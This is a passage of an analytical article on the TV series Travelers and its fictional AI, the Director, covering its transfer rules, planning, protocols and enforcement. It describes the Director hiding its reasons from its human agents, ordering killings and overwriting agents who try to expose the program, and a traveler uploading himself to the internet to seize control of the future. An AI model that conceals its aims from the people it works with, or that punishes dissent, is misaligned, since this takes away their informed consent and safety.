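# The Director in Travelers: a future AI that secretly rewrites history

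## What is Travelers, and what is the Director?

*Travelers* is a Canadian science-fiction television series about people from the future who take over the bodies of men and women in the twenty-first century. They come to prevent the disasters that ruined their own time and take their orders from the Director, an artificial intelligence that plans the whole campaign from the future. Brad Wright, a Canadian writer and producer who had co-created the three *Stargate* television series, created the show and wrote its first episode. It ran for 34 episodes over three seasons, from October 2016 to December 2018.

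### Production and origin

Wright developed the series with Canadian writers at the Canadian Film Centre, a training institute in Toronto, and Peacock Alley Entertainment produced it in Vancouver, according to Netflix's *Travelers, Starring Eric McCormack and Created and Written By Brad Wright* (2016). The Canadian channel Showcase broadcast the first two seasons, of twelve episodes each, and Netflix streamed them in other countries. Netflix alone commissioned the third season and released all ten episodes on 14 December 2018. TheWrap (2019) reported that Eric McCormack, the lead actor and a producer, announced the show's cancellation in a video on 1 February 2019, in which he called "Travelers Program 1" complete. The phrase alludes to the last scene of the series.

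The idea began when Wright was thinking about the things his daughters posted on social media, which "were going to be there for hundreds of years", as he put it in an article on Peacock Alley's website. In The Televixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling*, an interview from December 2017, he said that some of what people leave behind is untrue and will last as long as the rest. He also said that computers make it possible to tell exactly when an event took place, which led him to think of travelling back to a specific point.

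The plot uses both consequences. Exact timing lets the future send a mind into a particular body, but the untruths can make it choose the wrong one. Wright's first case was Marcy, a young woman with an intellectual disability. She and her social worker, David, had made up an online profile for her as a social exercise, and the future believed it. The traveler who arrives in her body is a medic who expected a healthy host. In the episode "Marcy", Grace, a programmer who was in charge of social media research and finding hosts, admits that she missed the condition. The Director's plans depend on the historical record, which McCormack says in TheWrap's *'Travelers' Star Eric McCormack on How Social Media Inspired the Show* will still exist in hundreds of years, "flawed as it is".

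### How a traveler reaches the twenty-first century

The travelers come from hundreds of years in the future, when few people are left alive. The series only partly explains what went wrong. The sixth episode, "Helios 685", explains the most. An asteroid of that name struck the Earth, and environmental collapse and devastating wars followed.

The future sends only a traveler's mind into the past. The mind needs a body to receive it, so the Director searches the historical record for someone who is about to die, called the host. To aim the transfer, the Director needs the time, elevation, latitude and longitude of the recorded death, which the travelers shorten to T.E.L.L. Smartphones with satellite positioning record a lot of this data, which is one reason the travelers arrive in the 21st century. The incoming mind replaces the host's a moment before death, and the traveler, who knows what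 is coming, then avoids the death.

The pilot, "Travelers", shows this four times in a row. Marcy fights off the men attacking her. Trevor, a high-school athlete, concedes a fight he would not have survived. Philip, a student addicted to heroin, drops his syringe just as his roommate injects a fatal dose, and Carly, a young mother, faces down the violent father of her child. When an interviewer from TV Show Patrol suggested in December 2016 that the series gives people a second chance, Wright replied that this was true only on the surface, because "every one of those people who is supposed to die did actually die". The pilot's fifth transfer fits that account less well. FBI agent Grant MacLaren was due to die that night while pursuing a murderer, but the four new arrivals kill the murderer before the fifth traveler takes MacLaren's body.

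Two limits on transfers shape much of the story. The first is that the Director cannot safely send anyone to a moment earlier than the most recent arrival, so if one attempt fails, the next has to land later. In "17 Minutes", a second-season episode, the Director sends one traveler after another into the same skydiver to try to save MacLaren's team from an ambush, and each has less time than the one before. The repeated overwriting also damages the skydiver, until the Director has to find another host. The second limit is that travelers stay in the past for the rest of their lives. They keep up their hosts' jobs, marriages, debts and habits as a cover, with little more to go on than public records and whatever the hosts posted online.

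Travelers normally work in teams of five: a leader, a medic, an engineer, a tactician and a historian. McCormack explained in Den of Geek's *Travelers: Not Just Another Time Travel Show* that the historian has memorised virtually everything about one city in one period. The episode "Update" adds that historians receive new versions of the record as the past changes, which the rest of the team may not know. The Director is limited by who died when, but it also chooses hosts for their usefulness. Wright told The Televixen that a planner would want young bodies, for their capabilities and the years left in them, and that an FBI agent would provide access. McCormack suggested to TV Show Patrol that MacLaren was worth waiting a day or two for because of where he worked.

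Once a team is in place, the Director sends it orders through messengers, who are usually children. The child stops what he or she is doing, speaks the Director's words to the travelers, and then carries on. The Director uses children because this doesn't harm them, whereas it may kill an adult. In "Grace", the last episode of the first season, a traveler named Ellis deliberately lets the Director speak through him, and it kills him. McCormack recalled for TV Show Patrol a scene in which a girl rides up on a bicycle and Trevor calls the messengers creepy, even though he knows why they have to be children.

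In the third-season episode "Naomi", a girl under the Director's control prevents an accident at a nuclear power plant, but the program inside her does not leave when its task is over. According to the Travelers Wiki, Grace says that this is nothing like a normal messenger program, which the wiki describes as simply delivering a spoken message. The episode summary in *Travelers: Naomi*, a viewers' discussion on MetaFilter, also has Grace explain that an interrupted program is still in the girl's brain. If both accounts are right, the Director speaks to travelers by sending a program back into a child, rather than by entering the child itself.

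### The main characters

The series follows one team of five travelers. Travelers have numbers instead of names, but in the present they go by their hosts' names. Metawitches' *Travelers: New Sci Fi Series from Netflix* (2016), a recap of the pilot, lists the numbers of all five members.

| Name | Number | Role in the team | The host's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant MacLaren | 3468 | Leader | Married FBI special agent |
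| Marcy Warton | 3569 | Medic | Intellectually disabled woman in the care of a social worker |
| Carly Shannon | 3465 | Tactician | Single mother with an abusive former partner, a police officer |
| Trevor Holden | 0115 | Engineer | High-school athlete |
| Philip Pearson | 3326 | Historian | College student addicted to heroin |

Trevor's low number means he was one of the first people to have their minds transferred. He occupies a teenager's body, but he is among the oldest people who have ever lived.

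Four other characters matter as much as the team. Grace Day is a counsellor at Trevor's school until Traveler 0027, one of the programmers who helped create the Director, takes her body in "Marcy". David Mailer is the social worker who looks after Marcy and later falls in love with her. Wright told The Televixen that the story needed someone who was not a traveler as a window into the travelers' world. Kathryn "Kat" MacLaren is the agent's wife, and she slowly notices that her husband is no longer the man she married. Traveler 001 was the first mind the Director sent, as a test. In "Ave Machina" he arrives in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 with orders to confirm his arrival and then die there. Instead, he runs and hides from the Director under his host's name, Vincent Ingram.

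### The three seasons in outline

In the first season, MacLaren's team and many other travelers deflect the asteroid ("Helios 685"), but later arrivals report that the future is getting worse ("Donner"). A rebel movement there, the Faction, rejects the Director's authority. Grace sends a reset code into the Director to shut the rebels out ("Grace"), and the season ends as the FBI bursts in on the team. By the second season, the Faction has used the Director's absence to send back large numbers of its own people. They spread a lethal virus ("Jenny"), which the team can stop only by restarting the Director ("U235"). Traveler 001 then takes the team's loved ones hostage and forces the team members to reveal on video that they are travelers ("001"). In the third season, the team works with the FBI's knowledge, while the Faction hunts down the travelers' archives and destroys most of them with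 nuclear explosions ("David"). The Director gives up on this version of history. Traveler 001 uploads his mind to the internet, where he can reach and take control of the future, and nuclear war begins. MacLaren sends his own mind back to 2001 and warns the Director not to send Traveler 001. The Director accepts that the first program has failed and starts a second ("Protocol Omega").

GateWorld's *Brad Wright On Stargate Movies, Origins, And SGU's Final Moments* (2018) quotes Wright telling fans early in 2018, before the show had a third season, "We know how the show ends." He hoped to make a few more seasons first. Nearly five years later he still wanted to make "a version 2 someday", according to The Companion's *Brad Wright on Amazon's New Stargate* (2022). He and the producer Carrie Mudd had tried to revive the series, and McCormack was willing, but Wright doubted that its audience had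 ever been large enough for Netflix to return to it.

### The Director

The Director is an artificial intelligence, but the series does not disclose this until "Grace", at the end of the first season. The name suggests a person, and the early publicity did not correct this impression. Netflix's 2016 announcement describes the missions without mentioning who orders them. Shortly before the Netflix release, Den of Geek wrote of "a mysterious director who's holding all the cards".

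Human programmers, including Grace, built the Director, which runs on a quantum computer in the future. It can lose power, and in "U235" the team revives it by leaving a power source at the spot where it will later stand. One of its key components comes from a meteorite, which the team has to collect and guard in "17 Minutes". Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3* (2019) quotes Grace as saying in "Trevor", "The Director needs programmers, people to collaborate." The recap goes on to describe her as the Director's equal partner, or even a mother to it, but that is a viewer's interpretation. In the quoted line, Grace claims only that the Director cannot do everything by itself.

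The Director never has a body. The closest it comes to a home in the present is the quantum frame, which Ellis builds in his barn so that the Director can download itself and escape the Faction. The Director itself orders the frame destroyed ("Grace"). In the third season it also speaks through Ilsa, an artificial intelligence built by a twenty-first-century engineer ("Ilsa"). Travelers therefore always hear the Director through someone or something else. Viewers learn about its motives largely from people who built it, obey it or are trying to destroy it.

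Wright has said much less about the Director than about his human characters, which fits his description of the show to TV Show Patrol as "a character drama wrapped in a sci-fi conceit". His clearest statement about the Director concerns its secrecy. The travelers "can't know the big picture", he told Den of Geek: "In the event that they were compromised, they simply don't know." Intelligence services limit what their agents know for the same reason. Wright's explanation, given before "Grace" aired, would apply equally to a human spymaster, and it doesn't address whether the big picture is a good one.

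He was happy to let a character complain about the Director's judgement. He told TV Show Patrol that Philip might well think "Great. Thanks, Director" on finding himself in the body of a heroin addict. He also told the site that the theme of the whole series is that people need to save themselves. "We cannot depend on people from the future coming back to save us," he said, and he wanted viewers to apply this to their own world's problems.

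A later interview, The Televixen's *Brad Wright Talks Travelers Season 2 Finale Reveals*, shows that Wright also thinks an enemy can fool the Director. In "001" the fugitive first moves his mind from Vincent Ingram's body into his therapist, Katrina Perrow. He arranges for the old body to appear on camera with a confession, which gives the Director an exact time and place to send a new traveler into it. The Director does so, but Wright explained that the body was empty by then.

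## How does the Director decide where to intervene?

The Director searches the historical record for an event worth changing and for a host who died close enough to that event. It then sends a traveler or gives orders to a team already in place. If the mission succeeds, it changes later history and the record of it. The Director reads the new record and plans again.

### The planning loop

The Director goes through this loop more than once with one boy, Aleksander Andrieko. In the first-season episode "Aleksander", he is a kidnapped child whose captors kill him in the original history. MacLaren's team rescues him without orders from the Director, so he survives. By "Protocol 3", in the third season, he is a disturbed youth with a horrific future, and the Director sends MacLaren to kill him. The time MacLaren spends with him changes that future, and the Director cancels the mission.

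A changed record can also turn a danger into an opportunity. In "21C" the team has to protect a girl who will one day be president of the United States. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, she originally loses a close election, and the country falls into civil war. On this account, the Faction is still acting on that result and wants to kill her as a child so that the election never takes place. The Director wants her alive because it has calculated that earlier changes now make it possible for her to win.

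The Director can change its plans at very short notice. According to MetaFilter's episode summary, the team in "Aleksander" is on its way to meet a new traveler when a messenger tells them to abort. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 8*, a recap of "Traveler 0027", quotes Traveler 0029, a programmer, as saying that the Director is "course correcting to within a fraction of a second". He turns out to be a traitor, so his claim may be unreliable, but Grace, who helped to build the Director, doesn't dispute it. She objects only to being lectured about algorithms she already knows.

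Outsiders often can't tell whether the Director is correcting an earlier intervention or taking a later step in the same plan. In "Bishop", MacLaren saves a congressman from a plane crash, and a traveler takes over the man's body. In "11:27", the Director orders the team to assassinate him and make him a martyr. The Director may have been responding to a new record, or it may have planned the assassination from the start.

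### Why every attempt uses up a chance

Each traveler must arrive later than the last one, so the Director can't keep returning to the same moment to fix its mistakes. Wright recalls in *Audio Articles*, a series of recorded essays from The Companion, that he made up this rule on the spot while pitching the show to Netflix. Someone had asked why the travelers couldn't keep trying to change an event until they got it right, and he answered with "some technobabble about ripples in space-time". He now calls the rule one of the show's most important, though he admits that the finale breaks it.

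The Director cannot send a traveler to a time before the most recent arrival. If a traveler arrives at noon to prevent a shooting at 12:15 and fails, the Director can send someone else, but only to a moment after noon and only into a host who is about to die nearby. Wright says this rule applies to all travelers together, so an arrival in one city closes off earlier times everywhere else. The need for exact timing also limits how far back the Director can reach, and Wright notes that it rules out going back to kill Hitler or Stalin.

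Grace's arrival in "Marcy" shows how much harm a delay can do. Trevor had taken the school counsellor, Grace's intended host, away from the accident that was due to kill her. Grace lost track of the counsellor and stopped all transfers for four hours until she found her again. According to MetaFilter and Metawitches, the court at Grace's trial in "Traveler 0027" hears that this interrupted other missions, including ones to prevent a train derailment in Germany and a terrorist attack in England. Under the rule, the Director could no longer reach those four hours once Grace had arrived.

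The Faction's arrivals close off the past in the same way. In "U235" Carly wonders whether the Director could stop the plague from ever happening. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 7* (2018) argues that it could have if nobody had travelled back in the meantime, but the Faction had. The Director has to send a cure instead. One viewer on MetaFilter suggested that the Faction could use the rule more drastically by sending its last traveler back only five minutes, after which the Director could never reinforce its teams again. The rule as Wright gives it would allow this.

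### The nine attempts in "17 Minutes"

"17 Minutes" follows the loop through nine attempts at one rescue. MacLaren's team has gone to a remote lake to secure a meteorite. In the history that the Director needs to preserve, Robert Fraser discovers the meteorite in 2068, after the lake has dried up. It contains an element that makes a room-temperature superconductor possible. The superconductor leads to quantum processing, better artificial intelligence and the transfer of minds, and eventually to the Director. Before the meteorite lands, gunmen in diving gear come out of the water and kill the whole team.

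Few people die near a remote lake just when the Director needs a host. According to Microsoft's *Ave Machina*, a store page with season synopses, only two possible hosts are within range and the probability of success is low. The Director starts with Carrie, a skydiver about to collide in mid-air with her brother, Wayne. A falling body would normally be a hopeless target, but *Anyone watch the Netflix series Travelers?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, points out that the skydivers film their jumps and track their altitude. The Director can therefore work out Carrie's T.E.L.L.

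The table follows MetaFilter's summary, which gives the fullest account. The Metawitches recap counts eight attempts because it leaves out Traveler 5007, who appears only as a failure on a computer screen.

| Traveler | Host | What the traveler does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | Carrie | Avoids the collision, asks the FBI for air support, takes a friend's car; a guard on the road shoots her | Reaches the lake too late |
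| 5002 | Carrie | Collides with Wayne, who falls to his death; tries to steal a pickup truck | A dog in the truck attacks her |
| 5003 | Carrie | Opens Wayne's parachute, lures the dog away with a sandwich, stabs the guard with a knife from the truck | Shouts a warning, but the gunmen still kill the team |
| 5004 | Carrie | Lands and staggers towards the car | Collapses |
| 5005 | Carrie | Cannot get up; begs her friend to go in her place | Dies; the friend doesn't understand |
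| 5006 | Carrie | Never opens the parachute | Dies in the air |
| 5007 | Carrie | Not shown | Failure on the screen |
| 5008 | Wayne | Rides a motorcycle off-road; the guard kills a truck driver while chasing him | The guard shoots him before he can warn the team |
| 5009 | Truck driver | Kills the guard and warns the team while 5008 is still running | The team survives and secures the meteorite |

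A different person makes each attempt, so no traveler remembers the previous one. The Director passes on what it has learned, and it learns a good deal from Carrie's camera. Traveler 5003 knows there is a knife in the pickup because 5002's footage shows it. The travelers have orders to switch the camera on, and one MetaFilter viewer concluded from this that the footage is the Director's only way of finding out what happened. Metawitches, replying to readers, suspects that the Director can see alternative timelines directly, since so many detailed records could hardly survive for centuries. The camera counts against this, because a Director that could see every timeline would have little use for a recording.

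The Director also seems unable to predict what it has no record of. The first traveler asks for air support within 17 minutes and learns that the nearest is at least 25 minutes away. The second runs into a dog that nobody had warned her about. The Director finds a route to the lake by trial and error, losing a volunteer with each failed attempt.

Carrie's body gets worse for two reasons. The first traveler arrives early enough to avoid the collision, but the later ones arrive too late and start out in an injured body. Repeated overwriting adds to the damage, and Traveler 5005 tells Carrie's friend there has been too much strain on the host. Metawitches reasonably asks why the Director kept using her when she was clearly no longer viable. After 5004 collapses, the Director sends three more people into the same failing body.

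Wayne's run fails too, but during it the guard shoots the truck driver. This gives the Director a new possible host with a known time and place of death, much closer to the lake than either skydiver. The Director can send Traveler 5009 into the driver without breaking the rule, because he dies after 5008 has arrived. Traveler 5008's mission is still active when 5009 joins it, so the Director doesn't have to start again, and the two travelers succeed together.

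The viewers on the Straight Dope board found the logic circular. The driver dies only because of events the Director started, and they thought the same was true of Wayne, whom Carrie knocks out when the transfer makes her lose control. A viewer on MetaFilter believed both siblings died in the original history, which better fits the store page's count of two hosts. On either reading, the Director's failed attempts produced at least one host.

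The most likely reason the Director didn't send a child to warn the team days earlier, again from the Straight Dope thread, is that it didn't know about the ambush until after it happened, and by then the earlier dates were closed. This assumes that messengers have to obey the same rule as travelers, and one contributor remembered an easy way around that rule. It is harder to explain who sends the second traveler if losing the meteorite means that nobody ever builds the Director. Some viewers on MetaFilter guessed that changes take time to reach the future, which would give the Director a chance to act before they arrive.

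### When the information is wrong

At the lake, the Director could correct its ignorance by trying again, but it had no such chance with Traveler 001, whose arrival is shown in "Ave Machina". The Director chose the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 because a test traveler who died there minutes after arriving would not affect the timeline. But the intended host left the room, and 001 arrived in someone else. The computer he had set up to confirm his arrival also failed. He fled and narrowly survived the plane's impact.

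Better data about the office might have put 001 in the right man, but it couldn't have shown whether 001 would stay there and die. By the second season, 001 is extremely rich and has been capturing and torturing travelers, according to *Tag Archives*, the Canadian television site TV, eh?'s collection of articles on the show.

Traveler 001 also contributed to the Director's best-known mistake, the choice of Marcy as a host, so an error in 2001 helped cause another seventeen years later. In "21C" Marcy recovers her host's memories and learns that the woman was not born with a disability. Traveler 001 had injured the host's brain by testing an unfinished mind-transfer device on her, and the invented online profile later hid the injury from Grace. The new Marcy has seizures and is close to death by the end of the first season, when Grace saves her by reloading the original copy of her mind, which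 erases all her memories of the twenty-first century ("Marcy").

Philip's case is less clearly a failure of the record, because a death from a heroin overdose at least indicates heroin use. But a transfer replaces the mind and leaves the body's addiction in place. The addiction affects more than his health. In the second season, a new arrival named Jenny takes on helping him with it. She belongs to the Faction, and she passes on the altered formula that spreads the deadlier virus ("Protocol 4", "Jenny").

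Even with accurate information about a death, a traveler may have too little time to avoid it. In "Protocol 6" the team steals antimatter and waits for the traveler who is meant to receive it. He arrives in a man who is killing himself and fails to stop the suicide, so the team has to improvise. A transfer also has almost no margin for error. "Close doesn't work," Wright says of the coordinates, and the show calls a near miss a misfire. In "Room 101" four travelers are meant to take over a family about to die in a car crash. Three arrive, but the historian's transfer into the daughter, Charlotte, misfires, leaving her with three strangers who look like her family.

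In the third-season episode "Archive", Traveler 7189, a mathematician whose mission is vital to humanity's survival, is sent into the body of Andrew Graeme, who is secretly a serial killer. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 8* (2019) describes Graeme in the opening scene, alone in a deserted place, burning the belongings of Aleksander's foster mother. The police arrest him moments after the traveler arrives, and MacLaren's team has to break him out of custody before he can do his work. In the original history Graeme would have died before the arrest, so perhaps nobody ever connected him with the murders. The Director can search only what someone wrote down or filmed, so a man who hides his crimes successfully looks like a suitable host.

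### Why success spoils the record

Even an accurate record goes out of date once the travelers begin to act on it. TheWrap observed after the first season that the team seems to have altered the future without remembering any of the changes. Its members still remember the history they learned before they left. This problem is worst for Philip, the historian, who has memorised what happened in a world where his team never arrived.

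Large missions change history, and so do the thousands of hosts who should have died but go on working, spending money and meeting people. Metawitches considers this a giant plot hole and supposes that the Director just adjusts for it. In "Donner", late in the first season, Philip notices that the results he bets on have begun to differ slightly from the ones he learned.

By "Traveler 0027" the differences are no longer slight. Carly's pay from a landscaping job doesn't cover her expenses, so she asks Philip for some of the team's money. He finds that their investments have collapsed overnight because the markets moved in ways he didn't expect. He then tests the rest of his knowledge and is wrong about 90% of the time, according to Metawitches. MetaFilter's summary gives no figure but adds that he no longer knows which horses will win.

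The Director's successes are only one cause of this. A few episodes earlier, the Faction had released a plague that killed people around the world, which must have disturbed the markets too. Prices and the results of horse races are also unusually easy to change. The meteorite in "17 Minutes" still falls into the lake when the team expects it, because nothing the travelers have done on Earth could change its path. Historical knowledge of this kind, which the plan to deflect the asteroid also depended on, should stay accurate much longer than knowledge of what people will do.

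Unlike Philip and its other agents in the past, the Director can read the new record as soon as there is one. The more those agents change history, the less they know about the world they live in. In the next episode, "Update", the Director orders Philip to a secret session where historians receive the altered history.

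## What do the protocols require, and why are agents not told the reasons?

Philip must keep the session secret even from his own team. This rule is one of the protocols, the standing orders travelers must follow for as long as they live in the past. Six protocols apply to every traveler, historians have one more, and the Director can invoke three others in special situations.

### The rules and what they cost

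The first seven rows of the table follow the wording in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 9* (2018), a recap of "Update". The characters seldom explain the rules, so most of the purposes are inferences from the episodes.

| Protocol | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mission comes first | Agents putting their own safety, or a friend's, above an order |
| 2 | Leave the future in the past and don't jeopardise your cover | Exposure, and news of the future spreading among agents |
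| 2H | Historians never discuss their updates with anyone | Teams learning what lies ahead of them |
| 3 | Don't take a life or save one, unless otherwise directed | Changes to history that the Director hasn't planned |
| 4 | Do not reproduce | Children who never existed in the original history |
| 5 | In the absence of direction, resume the host's life | Disappearances and other behaviour that would attract attention |
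| 6 | Teams stay apart unless instructed otherwise | One captured team leading an enemy to the others |
| Alpha | Suspends all other protocols for a time, so that a critical mission succeeds at any cost | A rule getting in the way of that mission |
| Epsilon | Applies when someone threatens the travelers' archives | Loss of the archives |
| Omega | Suspends all other protocols permanently | Agents serving a plan that the Director has ended, because the future is either fixed or beyond fixing |

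Following Protocol 1 can get travelers killed, and they may learn this very late. In "Bishop", MacLaren boards a plane under orders and learns only in the air that it is going to crash. He is supposed to save himself and one congressman while everyone else on board dies. In "11:27", an environmental activist changes her mind about bombing a research facility, and the Director tells Trevor to go in her place.

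Protocol 3 is especially hard on historians, who have memorised the deaths they may not prevent. In "Aleksander", Philip covers a wall of the team's warehouse with the names and T.E.L.L.s of people he has to let die, and eventually invents a mission to rescue one of them.

MacLaren breaks Protocol 4 when he and Kat conceive a child. In "Update", Kat is in hospital with complications when MacLaren sees a masked man leaving her room. The man is Rick Hall, the leader of another traveler team. He has injected something into her drip and will say only that it was for their own good. Kat's heart stops, and the doctors save her but not the baby. MacLaren blames Hall and attacks him. Hall then explains that the Director sent him with a drug to dissolve a clot that would have killed Kat too. Marcy, the team's medic, agrees that nobody could have saved the baby. If the Director had told MacLaren about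 the mission, he would still have lost his child, but he wouldn't have blamed Hall for the death.

Protocol 5 is more demanding than it sounds, because a host's life comes with obligations as well as a disguise. Trevor's football coach had sexually abused Trevor's host and the host's friend Kyle. In "Update", Trevor argues that going after the coach is part of his Protocol 5, while Philip warns him not to assign himself a mission. Carly has the same difficulty with her host's baby. MacLaren asks why she is fighting for custody. According to Metawitches, Protocols 2 and 5 both require her to behave like the child's mother.

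Because of Protocol 6, agents hardly know each other. In "Hall" the Director arranges for Hall's team to exchange a device with a Russian team, and the meeting turns into a shootout. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Analysis and Speculation* suggests that travelers might do better without the rule, because a network could help new arrivals and spot agents who were going rogue. But a network would also give an enemy who captured one agent a way to find many more.

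The Director can lift the rules as well as impose them. According to Microsoft's store page, it invokes Protocol Alpha in "17 Minutes", when its own existence depends on the meteorite. In "21C" it suspends only Protocol 3. According to MetaFilter's summary, it speaks through Anna, the future president, and tells two teams to protect her at all costs. Protocol Omega removes all the rules at once, along with the Director's guidance. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* (2019) recounts that after the Director invokes Omega, Boyd, a traveler in the body of a police officer, argues with MacLaren over making up their own missions.

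### What the historians have to hide

The update takes place in a nearly empty cinema, where Philip finds a seat labelled with his traveler number. The woman near him is there for the second time, and she points out a man on his third visit who looks full of dread. On stage, Traveler A-26 of the archivist program welcomes everyone to "Regional Update 4" and explains the pills in their bags. The two green ones are for chemical imbalances in the brain after the session. The yellow ones are for "projections", glimpses of alternate timelines that historians may see for the rest of their lives.

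A-26 then states Protocol 2H and warns the historians about what they will learn. The update covers information their teams need, such as investments and possible hosts, but it may also include the fate of teammates, loved ones and the historians themselves. It leaves out only the date of each historian's own death. The historians stare at coloured code on the screen while baroque music plays, and by the end Philip is openly crying.

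Philip uses the information immediately. He gives Carly a lottery ticket worth $86,000 and tells Marcy which numbers will win her $62,000, so that the team can rebuild its lost investments. To hide the update, he says that a messenger brought him a very detailed message. Metawitches calls this "technically, not exactly lies", which is too generous because, although the Director did help, no messenger recited those numbers to him. In "Aleksander", a real messenger had exposed a mission Philip invented. Protocol 2H now requires him to invent a message, and this time the Director has no reason to contradict him.

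The secret also affects Philip's friendships. When Trevor tells him that a traveler has taken over Kyle's body, Philip already knows that Kyle was a candidate. Metawitches' review *Travelers Season 2* (2018) guesses that historians can be honest only with other historians. Even this may be too hopeful, since A-26 states the rule without exceptions.

Philip can't explain his symptoms either. At the end of "Update" he sees his teammates comforting MacLaren across the room, and they fade away as he walks towards them. He throws out his yellow pills in the third-season episode "Philip". By "Archive" he is seeing three Trevors at once and bumping into his desk, and the real Trevor, who at first discouraged the pills, urges him to take them again (Metawitches).

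Hiding all this from the rest of the team arguably makes sense, because teammates who don't know that the update sessions exist can't lead the Faction to one. In "Philip", the Faction breaks into a session, kidnaps the historians and interrogates them. But the sessions also bring many of the best-informed travelers together in one room.

### Grace's reason for secrecy

The clearest defence of Protocol 2 comes from Grace, who wrote it. In "Traveler 0027" she is on trial for conspiring against the Director and interrupting the Grand Plan. MacLaren testifies that he didn't suspect her of belonging to the Faction because Protocol 2 had kept his team from knowing it existed. One of the judges, himself a programmer, asks who wrote that protocol, and Grace interrupts to say that they all know she did.

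Grace argues that teams in the past should not hear about every change in the future, because they would complete far fewer missions if they did. Agents would be "paralyzed by the fear" that their actions might harm the people they had left behind. This wording comes from Metawitches. MetaFilter's account of the hearing confirms that Grace kept interrupting but does not include this speech.

Protocol 2 therefore came from a human programmer, Grace, rather than the Director. It rests on her opinion of how people behave under pressure, though the travelers tend to treat the protocols as part of the Director's superior judgement. She isn't an obvious authority on that subject, since Metawitches calls her "a lousy school counselor". She cites no mission figures to the court, though she may have seen some. The Director can suspend protocols but usually leaves this one in force, so it has at least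 accepted the rule.

Brad Wright explained the secrecy by saying that captured agents can't betray what they don't know. "Room 101" supports this, since the Faction cages four of the team and interrogates them about the future. Grace's argument is about the agents' own state of mind rather than enemies, and it covers much less than the Director conceals. It justifies not telling MacLaren that his old home has vanished from history, but not hiding from him why a congressman has to die.

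"Helios 685" is evidence against her view. The team knows that deflecting the asteroid may change the future so much that its members are never born. Netflix's synopsis says that the mission "could possibly spell disaster for their own futures". They go through with it anyway, and many other travelers die helping them. But these travelers had trained for that mission above all others, so their courage may not show how agents would cope with a constant stream of bad news.

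In "Grace", the team hears forbidden news. All its members remember the collapse of Shelter 41, a refuge in the future, which killed thousands of people. Ellis, who left the future after they did, tells them that the people of Shelter 41 are alive and have founded the movement that became the Faction. Philip says that the Grand Plan seems only to have made things worse, and Carly asks how they can know that the Faction is wrong. Nobody is paralysed, but two of the five begin to doubt the plan within minutes, which is arguably the sort of effect Grace meant.

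The same conversation shows a weakness in her rule. According to TV Tropes, Protocol 2 forbids travelers to discuss the future even among themselves. Bloom, a senior engineer, had told the team in "Helios 685" that the future was less united than it had been. But they learn how much has changed only when they start comparing memories with Ellis and Grace, and Carly stops to ask whether they are "setting aside protocol 2 now".

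### Punishment by overwriting

The Director enforces the protocols with the same technology that brings travelers to the past. In "Donner" it tries to send travelers into a suicide bomber and his victims just before the explosion. The bomb goes off anyway and kills everyone except the bomber, whose body Traveler 4022 now occupies. Devastated by the failure, 4022 tries to reveal the traveler program to the authorities. He gets a hearing, but everyone in the room is a traveler. They convict him of treason, and the Director overwrites him with Traveler 4024, who has to serve the bomber's prison sentence.

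The Director has killed one agent and supplied another in the same instant. Outsiders notice nothing, because the same man goes to prison and there is no body to explain.

"Traveler 0027" shows how a condemned traveler can be overwritten without a hearing room. The team forms a circle around Traveler 0029, a programmer, and holds up phones that give off a high-pitched whine, and a new traveler wakes up in his body. The phones presumably pinpoint his location. In "21C," Carly reminds the others that the Director can overwrite or kill attackers as soon as they appear on camera.

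Enforcement is inconsistent. MacLaren breaks Protocol 4, yet the Director saves his wife. Still, an agent who gets a terrible order has to consider what happened to Donner, because stopping to question a genuine order could be fatal.

### The orders to kill MacLaren

Several travelers face this problem in "Grace". By then Grace has reset the Director, which put it briefly out of action, and nobody knows whether it is fully in control again. A traveler has taken over Charlotte, the girl from "Room 101", and murdered her traveler family. Philip insists that the Director must have sent this killer because nobody else can send travelers. Ellis has heard rumours that the Faction was building its own transfer system.

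Boyd, who has orders to assassinate MacLaren, then confronts him in a parking garage. He explains what is happening in the future and talks her out of it. To make the attempt look real, she fires and misses, and he shoots her twice in her bulletproof vest. Later, in Ellis's barn, Carly points a gun at MacLaren's face and says she has the same orders. She asks whether he still thinks she should do what the Director tells her.

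MacLaren survives because Carly and Boyd know him. Carly has loved him since before they left the future, and Boyd had helped him find his captured team in "Room 101". Nothing in the protocols would have saved him, since Protocol 1 puts the mission first and Protocol 3 allows killing when the Director orders it. Protocol 6 is meant to keep people like Boyd and MacLaren apart, and if they had never worked together, she would have had much less reason to hear him out.

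The episode never establishes who sent the two orders. Metawitches guesses that it was the Faction, which would have wanted MacLaren dead because of his loyalty to the Director. The guess is plausible, but Boyd and Carly had no way to confirm it at the time.

### The contradictory messages about the quantum frame

Meanwhile, Ellis is building the quantum frame in his barn, on what he believes are the Director's orders. Other teams have been making the parts for months. Then Trevor receives a text: "Traveler 0115. Mission Abort. Destroy the Quantum Frame."

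In the dialogue that Metawitches records, the three people in the barn try to work out who sent the message. Ellis suggests that Trevor's girlfriend could have sent it. Trevor answers that she doesn't call him 0115, which rules her out but not anyone who knows traveler numbers. Grace decides it must come from the Faction, while Trevor thinks the Director may be using the only channel it has left. Ellis cites his own mission, which came from the Director "personally" and not as a text. Grace points out that he received it before the reset, when the Faction could already have corrupted the Director.

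Her objection casts doubt on the earlier order as well as the new one. Metawitches raises the possibility that the Faction had been sabotaging the choice of hosts from the beginning, and that this may have been how Marcy and Philip ended up in unhealthy bodies. "21C" later gives Marcy's injury a different cause. But once an agent accepts that some past orders were false, it is hard to know which others to doubt.

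Trevor picks up an axe to smash the frame. Ellis threatens him with a shotgun and, in the confusion, fires. Grace throws herself in the way, and the shot passes through her and hits Trevor too. She tells Ellis to switch off the protective field around the barn so that the Director can reach them. Something starts to download into the frame, and a voice speaks through Ellis, telling Traveler 3468 to abort the mission and destroy the frame immediately. The message kills Ellis. MacLaren, who is 3468, takes the axe, but the FBI bursts in before he can use it.

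The text was probably genuine. The message through Ellis repeats it almost word for word, and the Director had good reason to want the frame destroyed, since the Faction uses it in the second season to bring in large numbers of its own people. If the text was genuine, Ellis shot two people to protect the Faction's way into the past because he trusted a channel that seemed more impressive.

Giving a reason might have prevented this. Grace, who knew the most about the Faction, was told only to destroy the frame. If she had also been told that the Faction would use it, she could have weighed that claim against what she knew.

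### Why strangeness is no warning

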